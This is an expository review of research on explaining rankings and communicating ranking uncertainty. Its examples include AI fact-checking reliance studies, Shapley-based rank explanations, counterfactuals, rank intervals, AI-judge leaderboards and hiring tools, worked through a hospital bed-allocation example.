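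People can behave very differently when they can see the evidence. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the system's certainty and two buttons that revealed the documents it had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

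One group also received a written explanation of where the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the system's certainty. A second group received reasons for the verdict, and a third received no real explanation.

| | Agreement and conflict explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
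| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The groups differed in how often they used the verdicts, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants found written explanations helpful, and many seem to have read them instead of some of the documents. Some found the explanations of agreement and conflict confusing, partly because a single explanation could list reasons for both raising and lowering the system's certainty.

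Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is crucial, and participants said it was the information they used most. But everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so it can't show how people would have done without them. The group without explanations read more but was no better at rejecting wrong verdicts. Participants could also choose more research without penalty, whereas a physician who delays a decision may harm the patient.

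The documents did not name their publishers, and the researchers told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Several participants tried to work out the sources anyway, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. The experiment therefore tested whether people use evidence, but not whether knowing its source helps them judge it.

### Working through the system's steps

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely on a system more appropriately if they follow the same steps as the system. The system split each claim into three smaller statements, checked each statement against passages from Wikipedia, and combined the results into a verdict of true or false. The 233 participants judged ten claims before and after seeing the system's verdict. The researchers chose seven claims that the system got right and three that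 it got wrong.

One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw the system's three steps and its answer to each. A third checked the three statements before seeing the system's answers, and a fourth did the same and also rated how useful each passage was. The last two columns of the table show averages of the results for individual claims.

| Version | Final decisions correct | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
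|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Steps displayed | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Steps completed by the participant | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Steps completed and passages rated | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Showing the steps encouraged overreliance. Among participants who had started with the right answer when the AI was wrong, the share who kept it (RSR) fell from 73% to 47%. Three plausible steps may have made a wrong verdict more convincing. Having people complete the steps themselves raised this share to 65%, but made them more likely to reject correct verdicts.

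He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI is misleading. It helped compared with displaying the steps, but on average it made no difference compared with showing only the verdict. Results varied greatly among the three misleading claims. On one, 26% of those who completed the steps were right, compared with 9% of those who saw only the verdict. On another, 15% of those who completed the steps were right, compared with 33% of those who saw only the verdict. Three claims are too few to show which kinds of error the method helps people catch.

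Rating the passages was meant to make people read more carefully, but it produced the lowest accuracy overall. It was also the only version that participants found significantly more mentally demanding than the others. Participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each correct answer, so some may have had little reason to make the extra effort.

Among people who completed the method's steps, the half who judged the individual statements more accurately got 70% of their final decisions right, compared with 58% for the other half. The more accurate half were more willing to accept correct advice, but no better at resisting wrong advice. Careful checking may have caused the difference, or the more accurate half may have been better fact-checkers to begin with.

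## Explaining why one option ranks above another

A physician who knows that the scan model contributed most to B's 0.58 still doesn't know why B is second, because B's rank also depends on the other four patients. If D's score rose from 0.40 to 0.54, D would still be fourth. If C's score rose by only 0.04, to 0.59, C would take B's bed. And if the hospital transferred A, B would move up to first without any change in B's condition.

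Even people who know the scoring formula can misjudge what decides the order. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, give the example of eight college applicants. Grades and a test each count for 40% of the total, and an essay counts for 20%. Yet sorting the applicants by essay alone gives the same top three as the full formula, and the same fourth applicant if a tie is broken the right way. This is because the six strongest applicants all have the same combined score for grades and test, so only the essay separates them.

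### Questions about a ranking

*A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* (Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) sets out eight ways in which ranking explanations differ. These include how many options and attributes an explanation covers, whether it describes one result or the whole model, and whether it requires access to the model's internal workings. The right explanation depends on the user. People making a decision usually want to know why an option ranks where it does, analysts want to see patterns across many options, and developers want to find faults in the model.

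In the hospital example, several easily confused questions differ in how many patients they involve. The last column adds the outcome to be explained, which is not one of the eight dimensions.

| Question | Patients involved | Outcome to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Why is B second? | B against everyone | Rank |
| Why does B get a bed? | B against the cutoff | Place in the top two |
| Why is B above C? | B and C | Gap between them |
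| What decides the order overall? | All five | Similarity to the original order |
| What would get C a bed? | C against the cutoff | Smallest sufficient change |

Most of the methods below use Shapley values and differ mainly in the value function, the number whose changes they share out as credit.

### What decides the order overall

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, explain a whole list at once:

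1. Choose some features to keep, and overwrite each of the others with a single value for every option, so that it can no longer separate them.
2. Rank the options again.
3. Compare the new order with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the number of pairs. Identical orders score 1 and opposite orders score −1.
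4. Repeat for other combinations of features and calculate Shapley values from the results.

With only the scan scores, the hospital's order becomes B, A, C, D, E. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order, so tau is 0.8. Across all combinations of the models, with ties counted as zero, the scan model gets 0.40 of the credit, the notes model 0.35 and the laboratory model 0.25. The notes model gets almost as much credit as the scan model, although B's bed depends on the scan model alone. The three models agree about most of the list, and their disagreement over B affects only a small part of it.

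Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on an invented hiring model that cut a candidate's score by 90% for not meeting the job requirements. When every candidate met them, that feature could not affect the order, and RankingSHAP correctly gave it almost no credit. Ordinary Shapley values, calculated from each candidate's score, still rated it as important.

They also tested the method on two search-engine datasets by comparing its ordering of the features with a reference ordering, which was based on the same Shapley quantity estimated from more samples. For the three most important features, the method was off by an average of 0.1 places on one dataset and 0.7 on the other, compared with 1.2 and 13.2 for the next best method. The test shows that the method calculates this quantity accurately, but it did not examine whether this is the right quantity to show people.

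Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, use a different value function. They argue that a measure of ranking quality should never fall when a document becomes more relevant, or when a more relevant document moves above a less relevant one. They chose normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines. One common version is

NDCG = sum over positions of [relevance ÷ log₂(position + 1)] ÷ the same sum for the best possible order

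If we use the hospital's fused scores as relevance values, swapping B and C lowers NDCG only from 1 to 0.997, because the two scores are so close. The same swap lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.8. An explanation based on NDCG would therefore give almost no weight to a change that decides who gets a bed.

Chowdhury and colleagues also adapt four conditions for sharing credit fairly to rankings, and conclude that RankingSHAP violates all four. Heuss and colleagues conclude that it meets the conditions because the Shapley value does. The two papers analyse different formulas. Heuss and colleagues share out the value of tau that compares the new order with the original, and the credits add up to the correct total (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1). Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a version in which tau compares the ranker's order with that of a simpler model built to imitate it, so their criticism does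 not apply to the method as Heuss and colleagues define it.

To test RankSHAP, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to rebuild search rankings from the credit it gave each word. For the top ten results of one language-model ranker, the rank correlation (tau) between the rebuilt and original orders was 0.59, compared with 0.45 for RankingSHAP. With 100 results, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.28, so even RankSHAP left much of the longer ranking unexplained.

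### Why one option is where it is

ShaRP explains a single option and lets the user choose whether to explain its score, its rank or its place in the top k. It keeps some of the option's features, replaces the rest with those of another option, and puts the altered option back into an otherwise unchanged list. It repeats this with different replacement options and combinations of features, then calculates Shapley values for the chosen outcome.

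For B, with the other four patients supplying the replacements and ties counted as half, the results are:

| Outcome | Starting average | Scan | Laboratory | Notes | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.44 | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.58 |
| Rank (places gained) | 3rd | +0.96 | −0.04 | +0.08 | 2nd |
| Chance of a top-two place | 0.375 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.125 | 1 |

B's laboratory score is slightly above the average for the other patients, so it raises B's fused score. But it also lowers B's rank by a small fraction of a place, and it doesn't affect whether B gets the bed. A physician who asked why B got the bed would not find the answer in the first row, which explains the fused score.

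The same thing happens in real rankings. Pliatsika and colleagues applied ShaRP to a ranking of 189 US computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to the score of Texas A&M, which ranked 34th, but systems research contributed most to its rank.

Explaining a ranking can also reveal that it depends on criteria that should not count. In a dataset of job applicants to a moving company, ShaRP showed that race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000. Race remained important after an adjustment meant to make the ranker fairer.

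The calculation can be slow. With 3,546 people and ten features, explaining one person's rank exactly took 33 minutes. Sampling cut this to about nine seconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

### When the ranking formula is secret

RankingSHAP, RankSHAP and ShaRP need to run the ranker again on altered inputs. Outsiders often can't do this, because the publisher releases only the final list and some of the data. *TRIVEA* (Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) trains substitute rankers to reproduce the published list and then explains the substitutes. For each option, it makes small changes to the attributes, records how a substitute's score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights show which attributes matter most for options like that one. This technique is called LIME, and the weighted sum is a local surrogate model, meaning that it approximates the substitute ranker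 only near that option.

Yuan and colleagues use the substitute's score as the value function. Using rank would distort the weights, because the option in first place can only stay there or fall. Their explanations therefore have the weakness of any explanation of a score, and also depend on how well the substitute reproduces the ranking. On a ranking of universities, one substitute had a precision of 0.98 for the top ten and another had 0.07. TRIVEA shows the substitutes' errors for each option, so users can ignore a substitute that places that option badly.

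A substitute can also get the order right for the wrong reasons. One that used only the essay would reproduce the top of the college applicants' list, and its explanation would suggest that grades and test results didn't count. Explanation methods can also disagree. Yuan and colleagues found that LIME and another method agreed on most universities but much less on a ranking of US states' finances. They evaluated their tool using two worked scenarios and comments from four experts. The experts liked the tool, but the researchers left controlled experiments to future work.

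### Why this one and not that one

The physician's practical question is about B and C. Because the hospital averages the three models' scores, each model's contribution to the gap between two patients is a third of the difference between its scores for them.

| Pair | Scan | Laboratory | Notes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.033 | +0.033 | +0.040 | 0.04 |
| A over C | +0.050 | +0.017 | +0.003 | 0.07 |
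| B over C | +0.083 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.03 |

All three models put A above C. B ranks above C because of a large advantage on the scan, though the other two models cancel nearly two-thirds of it. None of this is visible in B's own Shapley values, which were all positive when measured from the ward's base rate.

ShaRP (Pliatsika and colleagues) makes the same kind of comparison by replacing one option's features with the other's. Georgia Tech ranks fifth among the computer science departments and Stanford sixth, although Stanford has higher figures in three of the four areas. Georgia Tech's strength in systems research adds five places in the comparison, but its weaknesses in the other areas cancel almost all of that. ShaRP measures contributions from the midpoint between the two options, so its contributions add up to half the difference in rank.

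Subtracting one option's contributions from another's works only if each option has a single score. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) points out that real preferences often can't be represented by such scores. If the three senior doctors compared patients two at a time, a majority might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores could produce that cycle, so an explanation would have to treat each comparison separately.

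### What would change the order

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. C needs an average above 0.58 to get a bed, so an increase of just over 0.09 in any one of C's three scores would be enough. D would need an increase of more than 0.54 in a single score, which is possible only for the scan or the notes. No increase in a single score could get E a bed. Besides the pairwise figures, which show which model put B ahead, readers can use the counterfactual to see how small a change would reverse the order.

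Most work on counterfactuals for rankings concerns recommender systems, which rank products or films using a person's past choices. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) look for the past choices that put one item above another. They train a model to estimate how much each past choice matters to each of the two items, then score the choice by multiplying its importance to the higher item by one minus its importance to the lower one. Removing the choices with the highest scores should lower the higher item without lowering the other. The explanation is valid if the order reverses when the recommender runs again without those choices, and better if few removals are needed.

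Checking that a proposed change actually alters the ranking is essential. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček et al., 2025) compared two ways of finding changes to a person's history that would remove an item from the top k. The first only required the item's score to fall to the previous cutoff. About 30% of those changes left the item in the top k, because changing a person's history can also lower the scores of competing items. The second required at least k other items to score as high as the one being removed, so it explained the rank itself.

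A valid counterfactual can still be unhelpful if the change it describes is unrealistic. D would get a bed if the notes score rose from 0.30 to 0.85 while the scan and laboratory scores stayed the same, but few patients would have that combination of scores. Černý and colleagues therefore favour changes that resemble the histories of real users.

In document search, *CREDENCE* (2023) finds small edits that would lower a document's rank, and *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models* (2024) finds words that would raise it if added. Adding those words might not make the document more useful to a reader, because a counterfactual describes what the ranker responds to, which may differ from what it is supposed to measure.

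### Good explanations of arbitrary orders

The main limit of all these methods is that they explain whatever order they receive. Suppose the scan model's score for B should have been 0.70, not 0.80. With the correct score, B's average would be 0.547, and C would get the bed by 0.003. The pairwise explanation would show that the laboratory and notes models (+0.017 and +0.037 for C) outweighed the scan model (−0.050). This sounds as reasonable as the explanation for putting B first, so a physician could read either one and see no sign that a modest error had decided who got the bed.

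Accuracy tests don't detect this problem, because an explanation that reproduces an arbitrary order gets a perfect score. None of the eight dimensions in the design space covers how firm the order is, either.

A small experiment by Pliatsika and colleagues suggests that explaining rank could even hide the problem. Thirteen people each answered 22 questions about the ranking of computer science departments. Those who saw explanations of rank were slightly more confident and answered 73% correctly, compared with 67% for those who saw explanations of scores. With so few participants, this difference in accuracy of between one and two questions per person could easily be chance.

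The group that saw score explanations also distrusted the ranking more. One participant said of two departments that "the difference was almost imperceptible" and wondered why one ranked higher. Pliatsika and colleagues interpret the results as early evidence that rank explanations better support understanding and trust. But it is sensible to doubt the order of two nearly tied departments, and an explanation that removes that doubt could make calibration worse.

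### Few studies test reliance

Most user studies of ranking explanations measure whether people understand or like them. Chowdhury and colleagues gave 30 people sets of five passages with charts of word importance and asked them to work out the ranker's order. People who saw RankSHAP's charts put about 78% of pairs in the right order, compared with 76% for RankingSHAP and 62% for random charts. The paper reports a 19.1% lead over the strongest competitor, but that figure matches the lead over an older method, RankLIME, and the lead over RankingSHAP was about 8%. The study also counted agreement with the ranker as success even where the ranker was wrong.

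Recent studies of recommendations have a similar gap. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared explanations of film recommendations that gave only good points with ones that added a drawback, and measured trust by questionnaire. *Trust Me on This* (2026) comes closer to measuring decisions because people chose between a better and a worse AI answer before and after seeing explanations, but they did not use a ranked list.

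*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance on an AI that gave counterfactual explanations, though not for rankings. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key information about the case. More reliance helps only if the advice is right, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations using rules or examples often made people follow wrong predictions too.

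None of these studies measured whether people followed a ranking when its order was right and departed from it when it was wrong. A direct test could give physicians ranked lists, with and without pairwise explanations, in which some neighbouring patients were in the wrong order. It would need to count both the wrongly ordered pairs that physicians corrected and the correctly ordered pairs that they reversed.

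## Measuring and showing uncertainty in a ranking

B leads C by only 0.03, so a modest error in either score could have put them in the wrong order. To find out how likely that is, the hospital needs an estimate of how large the errors usually are.

Suppose each patient's true risk differs from the fused score by a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so about two-thirds of the scores are within 0.08 of the truth. The difference between two patients' errors then has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or 0.113, and

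P(B's true risk is higher than C's) = Φ(0.03 ÷ 0.113) ≈ 0.60

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The physician would be right to put B ahead of C, but only three times in five.

For more than two patients, simulation is easier than algebra. A computer draws a random error for each patient, adds it to the score, ranks the patients, and repeats this many times. Leaving D and E aside, 1,000 draws would on average give these results:

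| Patient | First | Second | Third | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 534 | 302 | 164 | 836 |
| B | 292 | 383 | 325 | 675 |
| C | 174 | 315 | 511 | 489 |

D would reach the top two in about 30 draws and E almost never, so leaving them out changes little. C gets no bed under the list, yet ranks in the top two in almost half the draws. The recommended pair, A and B, is the top two in only 511 draws, the ones in which C comes third.

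A and B are still the best choice for the two beds, because A and C would be right in 325 draws and B and C in 164. A physician with no other information should follow the list. The uncertainty affects how much other evidence the physician should need to overrule the list. A nurse's report that C is breathing faster could be enough reason to give C the second bed, but putting E ahead of A would take far more evidence.

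Patients with nearly tied scores can also have quite different true risks. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 1 in 8 chance that C's true risk is at least 0.10 higher than B's, so it may be worth examining both patients again before assigning the bed.

These figures are reliable only if the assumed errors are realistic. The hospital can't measure the errors directly, because it sees whether a patient deteriorates but never the patient's true risk. Errors that affect all patients similarly change the order less. If the errors for every pair of patients had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that B outranks C would rise to 0.65. But if the scan model overestimates the risk of patients like B, every draw starts from a score that is too high, and running more draws won't correct it.

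### From score intervals to rank intervals

A bootstrap doesn't require assuming a particular error distribution. The hospital would draw a new sample of its past patients at random, allowing repeats, then retrain the three models, score the five current patients and rank them again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of B's ranks would form its rank interval. The interval reflects uncertainty from limited data, but it can't reveal a fault that runs through all the records, such as a scanner that has always read too high.

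The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty if it treats related observations as independent. Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, ranked websites by how often AI search engines cite them. Some citations tend to appear together in the same answer, so the method resamples whole queries rather than single citations. True ties cause another problem, because the estimated ranks of two exactly equal options don't converge to the correct ranks however much data there is (Rising, 2021, *Uncertainty in Ranking*).

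A ranking can also stop changing before it is reliable. Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, distinguishes a ranking that has stabilised as data accumulate from one where the gaps between options are larger than the errors. Doubling the data narrows an uncertainty interval by only about 29%, so options with similar scores can take a long time to tell apart.

The width of a rank interval depends on whether the reader wants to know the rank of one option or of all of them. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software for rank intervals, uses the 2018 PISA mathematics scores of students in OECD countries as an example. For a reader interested only in the United Kingdom, the 95% interval runs from 7th to 23rd place. A reader interested in the whole table needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all being right. Five independent intervals that are each right 95% of the time would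 all be right only 77% of the time. Germany's simultaneous interval runs from 7th to 24th, while those for Mexico and Chile, near the bottom, cover only two places each.

Rising extends this to a set of possible orders:

1. Give every option a score interval, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values at once with, say, 95% probability.
2. Treat one option as firmly above another only if its whole interval is higher.
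3. Keep every order that respects those firm comparisons.

The true order is in the resulting set at least 95% of the time. For the five patients, each interval would have to extend about 0.21 on either side of the score. A's interval would start at 0.414 and E's would end at 0.406, while every other pair of intervals would overlap. The only firm conclusion is that A is above E, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible orders. B could hold any of the five places, and E could belong in the top two.

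Intervals for the differences between scores rule out more orders. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) uses such intervals to build rank intervals, and also builds sets of candidates that contain the true top few with high confidence. With ten pairs of patients to compare, a difference must exceed about 0.32 to count as firm. A, B and C are then firmly above E, which leaves 30 possible orders and excludes E from the top two. D remains a candidate for the top two, although the simulation gave it only a 3% chance.

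The results differ so much because the joint methods protect against any mistake anywhere in the list, whatever the true risks are. A regulator publishing a ranking of hospitals may need that protection, but a physician with two beds would learn more from the estimated chances for B and C. The joint methods can also be too cautious. In one of Rising's simulations, with 1,000 well-spaced values, each score interval had only a 50% chance of containing its own value, yet the set of orders contained the true order in 89% of trials.

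### When an AI judge supplies the comparisons

Developers often rank language models by how often people prefer their answers. Because human comparisons are expensive, many developers use another language model to choose the better answer. More AI comparisons will narrow the uncertainty intervals around the AI judge's ranking, but that ranking may still differ from the one people would produce.

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use a small number of human comparisons to correct a large number of AI ones. In its simplest form, the correction is

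corrected win rate = AI win rate on all cases − (AI win rate − human win rate) on cases judged by both

Suppose an AI judge prefers model X in 60% of cases overall. On the cases that people also judged, the AI preferred X 62% of the time and people preferred it 55% of the time, a difference of 7 percentage points. The corrected win rate is 60% − 7% = 53%.

The method then builds a joint confidence region for all the win rates and checks each pair of models. If the two models' win rates are not equal anywhere in the region, their order is firm. A model's rank set is the range of ranks it could hold. It runs from one plus the number of models firmly above it to the total number of models minus the number firmly below it.

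With enough human comparisons, these rank sets cover, at the chosen rate, the ranking that people's preferences would produce. This holds however poor the AI judge is, though a poor judge makes the sets wider. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples, and it assumes that new questions and voters resemble the old ones and that nobody votes strategically. The ranking also reflects what people prefer, which may be a confident wrong answer.

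Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 language models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They used 6,336 comparisons at a time and treated the ranking from all the human votes as the standard. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank differed from the standard for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After they added 990 human votes, it differed for only three. The rank sets from GPT-4 alone were narrower, so the less accurate ranking looked more certain.

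Newer AI judges are also unreliable at some tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so almost all the models' scores were consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

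*InsightPro* (2026) reports a better result on a related task. Three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The ideas came from six systems, so they may have differed more obviously in quality than the proposals in TASTE, which all came from one model. An AI judge that works well for one ranking may therefore need to be checked again for another.

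### How a few votes can change a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(model i beats model j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score i − score j))

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. This method can miss some reversals, but the recalculation confirms each one it finds.

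They also tested a ranking based on bootstrap intervals, in which a model ranks below another only if their intervals do not overlap. Several models can then share first place, and they counted any change to that group.

| Source of votes | Removed to change the leader by score | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
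| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| Webdev Arena, people | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| MT-bench, people | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

Removing just two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first. In those votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-bench was much more robust to removing votes, perhaps because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions.

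Even with bootstrap intervals, removing fewer than 1% of the votes changed the group in first place in four of the six cases. These changes were milder than replacing the leader. A new model joined the group in three cases, and one left it in the fourth. Any rule that separates models at a fixed line can leave a model so close to the line that a small change in the votes may move it across.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. A bootstrap measures this ordinary sampling variation. Searching for the worst case is more relevant when someone may have manipulated the votes or a few voters may have been careless. It also identifies which votes to inspect.

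### Rank probabilities in hiring

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, applied rank probabilities to a widely used hiring platform that scores candidates for each job. They could run the scoring system but not see inside it, so they measured how its scores changed when it had less information:

1. For each candidate, hide randomly chosen features of the profile and calculate a new score. Repeat this to get a range of scores.
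2. Draw one score at random from each candidate's range, then rank everyone.
3. Repeat the draws, and record how often each candidate takes each rank.

The result is a rank set with a probability for every rank. From it, the researchers calculated each candidate's expected rank, which is the average across the draws, and entropy, which measures how widely the ranks are spread:

entropy = −(sum over ranks of probability × log probability)

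A candidate who always takes the same rank has an entropy of zero. In the hospital example, using natural logarithms, B has an entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three possible ranks.

The researchers assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates for each job and a recruiter who would see 50 of them. Most candidates' ranks overlapped so much that the system could not separate them. The 50 with the best expected ranks were also very different from the 50 with the highest ordinary scores. Across 16 job listings, the two lists typically shared about 13 candidates, ranging from none for a business development job to 41 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job.

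Nair and colleagues see this as a reason for caution about hiring models, and it does show that the choice of method can decide which candidates get seen. It doesn't show which list is better, because hiding features tests how much a score depends on each part of a profile, not how well it predicts job performance. A candidate whose application rests on one outstanding qualification would drop sharply whenever the method hid it, even if the original score was right.

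The researchers had no record of how candidates would have performed, so they tested the idea on artificial data with a known true order. Averaging ranks over noisy scores recovered that order much better than a single noisy score did. But the noise in that test varied around the true values. Hiding parts of a real profile starts from the system's own assessment, which may already be biased, and averaging can't be relied on to remove that bias.

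Entropy may also direct attention to the wrong candidates. Someone who could rank anywhere from 400th to 600th has high entropy but no chance of being among the 50. Recruiters with little time would do better to review candidates whose possible ranks fall on both sides of the cutoff.

The prototype let recruiters switch from the ordinary list to one sorted by expected rank. A second table showed candidates with high entropy, and recruiters could choose how many of them to see. The researchers presented it to a half-day focus group of 30 people, including recruiters, human resources specialists and policymakers. The group was receptive to the general idea but said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and look for signs of soft skills that a system may miss. They also said that people would probably need training to use the tool.

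One participant pointed out that recruiters might see the uncertainty in the second table as a fault in the candidate, when it belongs to the model. Someone with an unusual career, who is hard for the system to assess, could then lose out because of a feature meant to help them. The researchers suggested combining the two tables. They did not test whether either version changed or improved recruiters' choices.

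### Confidence at each position

A single confidence figure for a whole list can hide where the uncertainty is. *EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two recommendation lists that both have 75% confidence. One is uncertain near the bottom, while the other is uncertain at the top, where mistakes matter more.

EviRank estimates confidence at each position when a language model ranks products for a user. It combines three signals from inside the model: how much better each item fits the user's history than the next one, how narrowly the model focuses on particular parts of its input, and how sharply its output probabilities change between positions. A modified Dempster-Shafer combination gives less weight to more uncertain signals. EviRank then adjusts the result for position and uses it to reorder the list.

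Yan and colleagues tested whether lists with higher confidence were better. When they compared the top five items of two lists from the model Qwen2.5, the list with higher confidence was the better one about 60% of the time for films, 67% for groceries and 71% for games. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative method gave 59%, 65% and 63%. With Llama 3, asking the model how confident it was worked slightly better than their method on two of the three datasets.

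These tests compare whole lists, so they don't establish that the figure beside any one position is right. The researchers also state that the figures are not probabilities of being correct. The training target is 1 when the right item is in first place, 0.63 when it is in second and 0.50 when it is in third. A physician who saw 0.63 beside B should not conclude that B has a 63% chance of belonging there. The study did not test how users would interpret the figures.

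### Ways to display an uncertain order

A plain list encourages people to think that one option is always better than the next. *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021) calls this "dichotomous thinking". The paper ranks ways of drawing data in charts and adds the probability that each one beats the next. The table shows this idea and five others applied to the hospital, using ordinary 95% score intervals of about ±0.16.

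| Display | What the physician would see | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Score intervals | B: 0.42–0.74; C: 0.39–0.71 | The chance that B is above C |
| Ties | A, B, C and D joint first; E fourth | Which two should get beds |
| Tiers | All five patients in one tier | Any difference between A and E |
| Linked probabilities | A over B, 64%; B over C, 60%; C over D, 91%; D over E, 96% | Each patient's chance of belonging in the top two |
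| Heat map | A grid of patients and ranks, darker where a rank is more likely | Where to draw the line |
| Cut-off zone | Bed for A; check B and C; ward for D and E | How firm A's place is |

Score intervals are familiar but easy to misread. A's and D's intervals overlap, yet A has a 97% chance of being above D. Treating options with overlapping intervals as tied, as the bootstrap version of the Chatbot Arena ranking does, therefore hides some fairly certain differences.

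Tiers have a related problem. D's interval overlaps both C's and E's, but C's and E's do not overlap. If patients with overlapping intervals must share a tier, D's overlaps put everyone in one tier. Splitting that tier would separate patients whose intervals overlap, which the intervals do not justify. Tiers work better when the scores have natural gaps. Rising ranked the 50 US states and the District of Columbia by average travel time to work, and the intervals divided them into four groups, but 38 states were in the same group.

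Rising recommends showing the score intervals beside a diagram that has arrows only between options whose order is firm. Rank intervals alone can hide a firm comparison, because two options may have overlapping ranges of possible ranks even though one always ranks above the other.

The heat map contains the most information. For three patients, it would be the simulation table with shading. For 1,000 candidates, it would have a million squares, most of them irrelevant to a recruiter who can see only 50 people. A cut-off zone leaves out most of that detail and identifies the cases where a closer look could change the decision.

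The Swiss National Science Foundation introduced a lottery for research proposals that were good but not excellent. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, 2021) proposes a statistical way to decide which proposals enter it. The method calculates each proposal's expected rank and an interval around it, then draws a provisional funding line based on the budget. Proposals of similar quality whose intervals cross the line go into the lottery.

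The hospital would also have to decide how wide to make the zone. If the zone covered patients with a 20% to 80% chance of belonging in the top two, it would include B and C. Widening it to 10% to 90% would add A. A lottery makes sense when the funder has no affordable way to learn more about the proposals, but a physician can often learn more by examining B and C again, and would need to choose at random only if there were no time for that.

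### How people respond to marked uncertainty

Most of these displays are proposals. Kumari, Achmiz and Kennedy (2016), in *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation*, tested a related question by asking 14 people, mostly computer science students, to rank three products, each rated by three sources. The researchers chose the ratings so that ranking by the average, or by the best two of the three, would give the same order. They then marked two to four ratings as uncertain in one of four ways.

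| Display of uncertain ratings | Rankings that matched the expected order |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty marked | about 85% |
| Range, such as 4.5 ± 0.5 | 89% |
| Asterisk | 73% |
| Red background | 56% |
| Red text | 45% |

Choosing an order at random would match about 17% of the time. Participants could see that the ranges were usually too narrow to affect the order, and they kept to that order. The red markings did not show how large the error might be, and most participants said they ignored ratings with a red background except to break ties. About half reacted to the red background with alarm or another strong negative emotion.

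This supports showing the size of an error instead of only marking that one exists. Kumari and colleagues treated a less predictable order as a sign that a display had communicated uncertainty. But their experiment had no correct answer, so it can't show which display led to better decisions. The experiment was also very small, and many participants saw the asterisk before the other displays.

Many participants said they preferred products without uncertain ratings when the choices were otherwise similar. A similar worry came up in the hiring focus group. If recruiters react the same way, marking a candidate's rank as uncertain would lower that candidate's chances, even when their true rank is as likely to be higher as lower.

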